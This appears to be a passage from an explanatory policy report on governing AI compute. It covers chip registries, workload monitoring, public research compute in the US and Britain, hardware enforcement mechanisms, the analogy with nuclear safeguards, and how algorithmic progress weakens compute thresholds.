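An international chip registry would track AI chips rather than training runs. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of a chip, and auditors would look for missing chips. Each chip would need an identity that a smuggler could not easily remove. The tiny differences that manufacturing leaves in every chip might serve as a fingerprint, though this needs more research. Makers would find it hard to keep chips off the registry, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce chips of the more advanced generations in 2023.

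The last mechanism, workload monitoring, is meant to show what the chips are being used for. Training and inference leave different traces. A cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges internet traffic with them, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. Classifiers that use power use, network traffic and chip activity as inputs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against a developer who tries to disguise the work. Sastry and colleagues prefer methods that confirm a few facts about a job and keep the rest private, since careless monitoring could expose users' secrets.

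### Allocation

Public compute for research requires less power over other people than any other mechanism on the list. A government buys or borrows chips and gives time on them to applicants it selects. Companies own most AI compute, and their share has grown far faster than the amount available to academics. Many professors have moved to industry, partly to get access to compute. This leaves fewer people to teach doctoral students, work on problems with no commercial value or check what companies claim about their models.

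In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, with contributions from more than 25 private partners. In September 2026 NSF announced a centre to run the resource, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. The centre will coordinate computing suppliers, run the website where researchers apply, and train users. NSF's call for applicants, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, offered a single award of $35 million.

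NSF wants the centre to turn the pilot into "a sustained national capability". NAIRR still had no permanent basis in law when the agency made the announcement, although earlier that year senators from both parties had reintroduced a bill to create one.

A separate $100 million programme will support up to ten regional AI hubs, because NSF says access to AI infrastructure "remains highly uneven across the nation". The federal money will pay for coordination, skilled staff and teaching. States, universities, companies and philanthropists are expected to contribute most of the resources needed to build and run the computers.

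Britain has put more public money into the machines themselves. The first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR) cost £250 million and paid for the supercomputers Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, according to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026). The government has since pledged more than £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. In January 2026 it announced another £36 million to expand Cambridge's capacity sixfold by the spring. Researchers and start-ups use the machines free of charge, and Dawn had by then supported over 350 projects, according to *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), a release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

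These programmes are small compared with the largest private sites. Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection* gives Britain's target for 2030 as 420 exaflops, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations per second. That equals 420,000 H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. If the target counts faster, less precise arithmetic, as manufacturers' figures often do, the equivalent could be about a quarter of that. Both numbers are well below the lower estimate for Colossus 2 alone. Public compute can therefore support a great deal of research, but it will not let universities train models on the scale of the leading companies.

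Governments also have to choose between owning computers and paying for time on commercial ones. Cloud credits are quicker to hand out and draw on the providers' experience, but they send public money to the companies that already dominate the market. Either way, laboratories need people who can program the chips. Sastry and colleagues add that subsidised projects need oversight too, because badly supervised public funding has paid for dangerous research in other fields.

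It is still hard to say how much these programmes achieve. How many projects would have gone ahead anyway cannot be worked out from the number of projects. Britain published its first official evaluation of AIRR in November 2026, but Salmon says it covers the set-up and early operation of the facilities, a stage too early for judging the research.

A government can also allocate compute according to a project's purpose. Under a principle called differential technological development, it would give compute first to work that reduces risk, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws, so that defences are ready before the attacks. This matters more as capable AI becomes cheaper, because no authority will be able to control every computer that can run a harmful model. The largest clusters could still be used to develop protection against such models.

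The second allocation mechanism redistributes compute between countries or within them. Export licensing does this by reducing some countries' access to it. Governments could also increase the supply in poorer countries, most of which have few large data centres. Sending chips would achieve little where electricity and cooling water are short, so Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some capacity in existing data centres for users in those countries at a subsidised price.

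The remaining two mechanisms are much more ambitious. To slow AI as a whole, a government could limit the number of AI chips that factories may produce each year. This would raise prices, hurt the users who can least afford them, and discourage investment in new factories. The limit also wouldn't let the government decide who gets the chips.

A "compute reserve" would avoid some of these problems. One government, or several together, would buy most of the best chips at market price and release them at a chosen rate. In one version, the reserve would review the state of AI safety every six months. If progress seemed too fast, it would release half of each order and hold the rest for at least another six months. Chipmakers would still be paid and have a reason to expand. But the public would bear the cost, and stored chips lose value as better ones appear. Sastry and colleagues also note that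 societies rarely trust officials with power over the pace of an entire technical field.

Finally, countries could build a large AI cluster together, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. As each member put more into the joint project, it would have less left for a secret project of similar size. Rival states could therefore raise their contributions step by step and build trust as they went. But an oppressive government might gain control of the single organisation that held the most advanced AI.

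### Enforcement

Governments can enforce most AI rules with fines and prosecutions, but control over compute also gives them ways to make a breach difficult.

Governments can most easily enforce rules on AI through cloud providers. The law could require a customer to submit an independent audit of its model before renting enough chips for a large deployment, and require the provider to cut off customers that break the rules. Sastry and colleagues think a regulator should set the conditions, because a provider earns more by approving customers. Customers can avoid these controls by moving to a provider in another country or buying their own chips.

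A government could limit networking between chips that buyers own. It would require chipmakers to design chips that exchange data at full speed only within a fixed group, called a pod, and far more slowly with anything outside it. A buyer could use one pod for ordinary work but could not easily join hundreds of pods into a supercomputer. The government would need authority over the few companies that design AI chips, but it wouldn't have to monitor how buyers used the chips. With these limits in place, it could also allow exports that it would otherwise have to forbid.

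The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, asked for technical ideas of this kind when it revised its chip rules in October 2023. One resulting proposal would hold traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. Suppose that a pod is helping to train a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, and has to send two bytes for each parameter through a single link at that speed:

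(405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes) ÷ (10^9 bytes per second) = 810 seconds

In conventional training, the chips share their results after every step, which often means every few seconds. A wait of thirteen and a half minutes each time would make the run impractical.

Newer training methods need far less communication. The model INTELLECT-1 was trained at scattered sites that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the wait in the example would take up about a quarter of the total time, and compressing the data would reduce it further. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters, for which the transfer would take 20 seconds. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier models, but they have already weakened the case for a networking limit.

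A low limit would also obstruct scientific simulations that need many connected chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative study of what speed limit would prevent frontier training but still allow this other work. A limit built into new chips also would not affect chips that companies already own.

Under remote enforcement, each chip would carry a digital licence that a regulator would renew at intervals. If the licence expired, the chip would stop working or slow down. One proposal from the research organisation RAND would slow it to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The most detailed design, by Petrie, scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit controls logic that the chip needs to work and counts down an allowance of use that only a new licence can refill. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million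 transistors, about half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

According to the 2026 review, circuits this small probably don't leave enough room for protection against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage. The review also argues that the right level of protection depends on the opponent. A company that wants to avoid a fee will probably attack the software, which existing security features can make difficult. A state laboratory could open a chip and alter it under a microscope, but it couldn't realistically do this to thousands of them. The review recommends designs that leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, because a chip that nobody can break into may be impossible to build.

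The political objections may be harder to overcome. Anyone who stole or misused the power to withhold licences could shut down computing across a country. Countries that import chips would give this power to the country that designs the chips.

Under multiparty control, chips would start a very large training run only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had signed it electronically. No developer could then take an extreme risk alone. But every signatory could veto research that might be useful, and would need to know enough about the run to judge it. Designers also have to decide what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

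### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those at the third level still need research and development, and "speculative" mechanisms are ideas with no clear way to build them. The ratings are based on published literature, not tests, and a mechanism can be deployable even if no government has adopted it.

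The table matches these ratings to the visibility and enforcement mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues describe. The review does not rate public spending, so the allocation rows describe what governments have done.

| Function | Mechanism | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimates from public information | In use |
| Visibility | Reports on large training runs | Deployable; duties based on compute in force in the EU and California. Identity checks on cloud customers are near-term |
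| Visibility | International chip registry | Near-term |
| Visibility | Workload monitoring | Deployable where cloud providers cooperate; cryptographic proof of what a chip did needs research |
| Allocation | Compute for beneficial AI | Operating: AIRR in Britain, NAIRR as a pilot in the United States |
| Allocation | Redistribution between and within countries | Export controls in force; reserved capacity for poorer countries is a proposal |
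| Allocation | Changing the pace of AI | Subsidies for chip factories in use; production quota and compute reserve are proposals |
| Allocation | Joint project that includes rival states | Proposal |
| Enforcement | Networking limits | Speculative inside chips; near-term for limits on the size of clusters |
| Enforcement | Remote licences and off-switches | Need research and development |
| Enforcement | Multiparty control of training runs | Speculative; no prototype |
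| Enforcement | Access rules applied by cloud providers | Deployable; providers already suspend accounts |

Mechanisms that rely on records, contracts and public money are mostly available now, but those that have to work against an uncooperative owner mostly aren't. By one estimate in the review, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count operations on the chip, and it would take another four years for enough chips with meters to be in use. If the companies had started in 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

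### How the functions depend on each other

Suppose a law forbids training a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence, and the government refuses to give a company one. The refusal has an effect only if officials can find out that the company is training anyway, which chips it is using, and who can switch them off. If the company bought smuggled chips and put them in an unregistered building, the government has nobody to send an order to, whether it is enforcing a licence requirement or a compute cap.

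An expiring licence inside the chip seems to avoid the problem, since the chip stops by itself wherever it is. But the regulator still has to decide which renewals to grant, and for that it needs to know who has each chip and where. The chip could supply part of the answer by replying to a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the time *t* that the reply takes sets a maximum distance:

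distance ≤ (speed of light × *t*) ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Brass and Aarne, whose work the 2026 review draws on, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The review rates the software version as near-term. However, a chip that never replies remains missing unless its licence also expires.

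Visibility depends in turn on the other two functions. Developers have more reason to report honestly when a false report can lead to a fine or the loss of their rented chips. A government can also reward disclosure, for example by giving subsidised compute only to laboratories that report how they use it. It then has to check that the laboratories use it as promised.

A government's policies can also work against each other. In June 2026 UKRI, Britain's public research funder, announced £60 million for two new AI laboratories. One will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without vast centralised computing power. If the laboratories succeed, researchers who cannot get time on a large cluster will benefit, but limits on cluster size will restrain fewer developers.

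## Is controlling AI chips like controlling nuclear material?

Plans to register chips and inspect data centres borrow heavily from nuclear arms control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. The nuclear model's record makes its appeal easy to understand. No state that pledged under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons has acquired them while still a member, although North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal.

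### How nuclear controls work

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and weapons need about 90 per cent. A state can rearrange the same centrifuges to produce either. It can also make a bomb from plutonium, which forms in reactors and is separated from the used fuel at a reprocessing plant.

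*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that nuclear controls concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step towards a weapon. Designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Both materials are also rare and radioactive, so inspectors can track them unusually well.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear facilities and requires their operators to keep accounts of the material inside. IAEA inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material between visits.

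The IAEA also has to decide how large a loss of material matters. Its "significant quantity" is an estimate of how much one weapon requires, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. The figure is higher for material that needs more processing, up to 10 tonnes for natural uranium. Baker cites critics who think a state could build a bomb with between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

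Inspectors don't have to measure everything. If a fraction *f* of the items in a store is missing or fake, and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad item is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the items in a store are bad, checking about 230 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection with the most sensitive nuclear material. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the store, so the method would work equally well in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

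### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues match the two production chains stage by stage:

| Stage | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Uranium ore | Silicon and other materials |
| First process | Mining and milling | Chip fabrication |
| Intermediate product | Yellowcake, a uranium powder | AI chips |
| Second process | Enrichment | Training |
| Final product | Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | Model below or above a given level of capability |

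Enriching uranium and training an AI model are both slow and expensive, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses. But the analogy is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Enrichment uses up yellowcake, whereas training processes data and does not use up the chips. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like yellowcake, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

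Nuclear inspectors ordinarily track kilograms of material into and out of a building. Chip inspectors would have to count machines that can produce one model after another, and then find out what those machines had produced. The closest nuclear precedent for counting machines is the 2015 agreement with Iran, which provided for continuous monitoring of the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones. That agreement covered a single country and broke down after the United States withdrew in 2018.

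### A significant quantity of compute

The American states' threshold of 10^26 operations can stand in for the IAEA's 25 kg. At the speed and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, one H100 performs the following number of operations in a year of about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds:

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year

10^26 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 7,900 chip-years

A developer could reach the threshold in a year with 7,900 H100s. The servers holding them would draw about 10 megawatts, roughly a seventieth of the estimated power of Meta's Prometheus site. If the world's 20 million or so AI chips were all H100s, 7,900 would be 0.04 per cent of the total. An agency would need records accurate to about one chip in 2,500 to notice the loss of one significant quantity.

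Nuclear inspectors plan around "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The IAEA usually visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that it can detect a diversion before the state finishes a bomb. The equivalent for the earlier example of 20,000 H100s is the 145 days they would need to reach 10^26 operations, so quarterly visits would be enough. A site with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, would need less than two days if a single run could use all of it efficiently. Inspectors would need permanent instruments on site to monitor a facility of that size.

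Physics sets a minimum for the nuclear figure, because a chain reaction dies out when too little fissile material is close together. The exact number is disputed and partly a convention, but uranium's explosive properties do not change from year to year. Legislators chose the threshold of 10^26 operations, and training a model with slightly fewer does not make it harmless. The equivalent in chip-years is even less stable. A chip twice as fast as the H100 halves the figure to about 3,950, and with H100s, raising utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent cuts it to about 6,300. Better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability.

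Hendrycks and colleagues compare the effect of compute on a model's capability to the effect of fissile material on a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and performance on standard benchmarks. This correlation supports using compute to rank models of very different sizes. But a compute equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards would have to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

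### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips emit no radiation, so radiation detectors at ports cannot find them. A training run also leaves nothing like the particles that uranium enrichment scatters. IAEA inspectors in Iran wiped surfaces at three suspected sites and found traces of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Inspectors at an empty data centre would have no similar test for what its chips had computed.

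Electricity use and heat give inspectors partial evidence of large-scale computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that inspectors could roughly estimate a site's computing operations from its energy use, and that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Heat reveals a cluster only while it is running.

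The commercial uses of chips cause a bigger problem. A laboratory can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring the share of uranium-235, but identical chips can train a dangerous model or run a customer-service chatbot. An undeclared enrichment plant is strong evidence of a weapons programme because, as Baker notes, states generally have no peaceful reason to hide one. A company might keep a data centre secret just to hide its plans from competitors. Finding a secret cluster would therefore justify an inspection, but it would be much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than finding secret centrifuges.

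Because chips improve every year, regulators have to keep revising which ones they control, whereas the IAEA can use the same significant quantities for decades. (Nuclear technology also improves, and critics say faster centrifuges have made the IAEA's inspection intervals too long.) But a smuggler's stock of chips loses value as better ones appear, while stolen uranium-235 keeps its value almost indefinitely.

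The difference that most weakens the comparison is that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Plans for a nuclear weapon have often not been enough for a state to build one, because it also needs the material. But a person with moderate expertise can use published weights without paying to train the model. Sastry and colleagues find no parallel to this in nuclear proliferation. If highly enriched uranium could be copied like model weights, one stolen sample could supply every buyer in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine chip tracking with stronger protection of weights.

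Advanced chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear material, because some steps in making them depend on a single company. By contrast, the dual-use goods restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a 2019 count that Sastry and colleagues cite.

### Chemical precursors as a rival comparison

Chemical-weapons precursors, the ingredients of poison gases, resemble AI chips more closely than nuclear material does on some of these points. They are not radioactive, and industry uses many of them in bulk. One precursor of mustard gas is also an ingredient of ink. Possessing a precursor is therefore little proof of a weapons program, so officials have to ask who is buying, how much, and whether the order fits the buyer's business. Exporters of AI chips face much the same questions. Hendrycks and colleagues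 compare chips to both precursors and fissile material, and point to the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials.

The chemical comparison is also imperfect. Many countries have a chemical industry, so a buyer who is refused in one place has more alternatives than a buyer of advanced chips. Limiting shipments of precursors also limits how much gas can be made, because the reaction uses them up, whereas a chip keeps working for years after it is sold. Precursor controls are the better model for deciding who may buy chips. Nuclear safeguards offer more guidance on inspecting a few very large sites afterwards, but neither approach deals with copying.

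### How writers on AI use the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its findings, AI changes faster than international bodies can respond, and private companies lead AI development. Governments also lack a shared view of AI's danger like the one they formed about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

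Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides cautionary examples. A frequent example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A country that cannot buy advanced chips could object to a chip treaty on the same grounds.

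This defence is reasonable but modest. Hatz selected works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is not surprising that they contain some. A comparison can also inspire good questions without showing that a particular control will work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* takes the analogy further by applying actual nuclear procedures to chips. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and inspectors would verify the disposal of obsolete ones. These controls are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain the great powers.

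Most of this is ordinary stock control and does not depend on radioactivity. The weak point is their claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is doubtful for the 10-megawatt building in the calculation above.

### What nuclear inspections can teach

Baker, then at Stanford, studied nuclear verification and did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI. He compared treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, arms-limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failures, although earlier, weaker systems had some. This evidence is limited because a secret programme that succeeded would not appear in it, and few states have seriously tested the strongest systems.

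As far as Baker could find, no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under standard IAEA safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. Iraq's programme, which came close to producing a weapon, operated in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting, and outsiders discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. If a chip regime inspected only declared data centres, states could evade it by building secret ones. A chip registry would help, because inspectors could tell that a chip was missing even if they didn't know where it had gone.

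After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that accepts it. Inspectors still depend on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Many states have not signed the protocol, and the search for hidden activity is slow even in those that have. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished assessing 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

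Compulsory declarations help even when a state lies, because they give inspectors details to check. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged to be very likely a secret reactor. Inspectors could similarly compare a developer's account of its training runs with its chip purchases and electricity bills.

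Inspections can work without revealing secrets. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the design. Baker thinks AI verification could become similarly manageable if engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing data or code. He estimated that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, if the rules covered only very large training runs in data centres. The number of large sites has since grown, and the on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs that inspectors would need most are still not ready.

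Baker's other condition is that states start early, even with an incomplete system. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and states accepted wider inspections as they gained experience. When the IAEA strengthened its system in the 1990s, it could adopt some changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Changes that each state had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. A chip registry could avoid part of that delay if its founding agreement let inspectors add new types of chip and new sites without another treaty.

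## Does algorithmic progress defeat limits on compute?

Even an accurate chip registry can lose its value if developers need fewer chips each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as the company's GPT-3 did in 2020. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

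Developers get more from the same compute by finding better network designs, training methods and data. Researchers call the gain algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from the data. They usually measure it as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that requirement falls *r*-fold each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take the following number after *t* years:

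C(t) = C₀ ÷ r^t

A developer can also get a better model with the same compute, as if it had *r* times as many chips. Researchers call physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain "effective compute".

### How fast the requirement falls

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training data counts for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), falling to roughly a third each year.

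This estimate covers pre-training only, so it misses gains from fine-tuning and reasoning methods. The effect of better methods is also hard to separate from that of bigger budgets, because developers improved methods and raised budgets at the same time. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to more compute and the rest to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold that other researchers derived from prices.

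Benchmarks go out of date quickly, which makes long-run comparisons difficult. To get round this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They related that scale to training compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by this factor:

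e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall, the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold fall, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. The calculation also assumes that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, but the data were too sparse to test this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international cap on training runs, published much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, the post's author drew a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a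 weighted average of the lines.

A single model can distort these lines. At one level of the index, the estimated rate was about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, although methods had not improved tenfold in that week. After a critic objected, the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which left the median at 16 and reduced the average to 44. The author expects a rate of about 20-fold a year, which is lower than the title suggests, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

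The MIRI post measures catch-up, or how quickly anyone can reproduce a capability a leading developer has already reached. Followers know the capability is possible, can copy published methods and can often train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up may therefore be faster than progress at the frontier, and its rate matters more for the spread of a dangerous capability.

Epoch AI's newsletter article gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. The article calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A tenfold rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out less than six years earlier. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain this gain, and better data probably explains part of it.

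Another explanation is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. As Epoch AI describes the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at larger scale, and progress could slow when compute stops growing. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the figures for larger runs are extrapolations over five orders of magnitude.

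### From a data centre to one server

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. A single server with eight H100s, running for a year at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, performs about a thousandth of that:

8 × 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

The time until the server is enough is therefore:

t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(r)

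| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until one server is enough | Years across the estimate's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 6.3 | 3.7 to 11.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 3.9 | 1.8 to never |
| Epoch AI, newsletter | 10-fold | 3.0 | 1.8 to 10 |
| MIRI, author's own expectation | 20-fold | 2.3 | 1.3 to 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 | not given |

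Changing the starting point or the hardware shifts these dates less than the uncertainty in *r* does. At a threefold rate, starting from the 5 × 10^26 operations used for Grok 4 adds a year and a half, and replacing the eight chips with one adds 1.9 years. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, someone who can always spend the price of today's server would wait 4.6 years instead of 6.3.

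The calculation depends mainly on the rate persisting and applying to the dangerous capability. The estimates come from text prediction and general benchmarks, and none measures how quickly the compute needed to train a model that can design a weapon or break into a network is falling. A 1,000-fold fall is also a long extrapolation. The threefold trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They warn that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models can ever match much larger ones.

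Memory also limits what the owner of eight H100s could train. Conventional training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so the chips' combined 640 gigabytes can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. The owner would also need the newest methods, good data and enough skill to succeed without many trial runs, and the figure of 10^23 operations accounts for none of these. These obstacles could add years to the dates in the table, but the compute requirement would still fall.

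### Who gains from better methods

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone can do more with the compute they have. Because this also benefits the developers with the most compute, they will usually be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

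Suppose a leader trains with 5 × 10^26 operations and a follower with 10^23. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and both developers use them, each one's effective compute triples, and the leader still has 5,000 times as much as the follower. If the leader also increases its physical compute fivefold, the recent annual trend for frontier models, its effective compute grows 15-fold. Through algorithmic progress alone, at the same threefold rate, the follower would need almost eight years to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will probably have advanced further by then.

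Algorithmic improvements that work best at large scale strengthen the performance effect, because followers with little compute gain less from them. Secrecy also strengthens it, because a leading developer that doesn't share its methods raises only its own effective compute.

This argument supports controls meant to preserve a lead, but it is less reassuring when the danger comes from a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon does not become safer because someone else has a better model. The leader's head start then helps only if governments and companies use it to prepare. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues for overseeing frontier developers on these grounds, since they can show what is coming while there is still time to develop safety practices and defences. On the figures above, that time could be more than six years or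 less than two.

The head start can also disappear sooner. A leader that publishes its model's weights gives followers the capability at once. If extra compute stops improving results on some task, followers can catch up on it because the leader's larger clusters no longer help.

### Capability that training compute does not measure

Developers can also improve a model after the training run whose compute regulators count. Fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. To allow for a 30-fold gain, a regulator worried about models as capable as those trained with 10^26 operations would have to set its threshold at about 3 × 10^24.

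Inference scaling means using more compute each time a model answers, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 60 independent attempts. Repeated attempts are useful when someone can easily check the answers, as with a computer program that either runs or fails, but they help little when nobody can recognise the right answer.

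*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough inference, but it cites no experiment for these numbers. Inference scaling also still requires chips. It moves computation from one large training run to each use of the model, so *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters that a government could already be monitoring.

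The MIRI post is more pessimistic because a single harmful task can cost little. It cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic replied that today's models are far from catastrophic capabilities, and that the cost of inference matters for the valuable tasks they can do now. The disagreement is about how much inference a dangerous task will need, which probably varies by task.

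Distillation lets a developer train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. The 3 per cent does not include the compute Google used to train BERT. A regulator who looks only at the student's training run will therefore underestimate the compute that went into the student's abilities.

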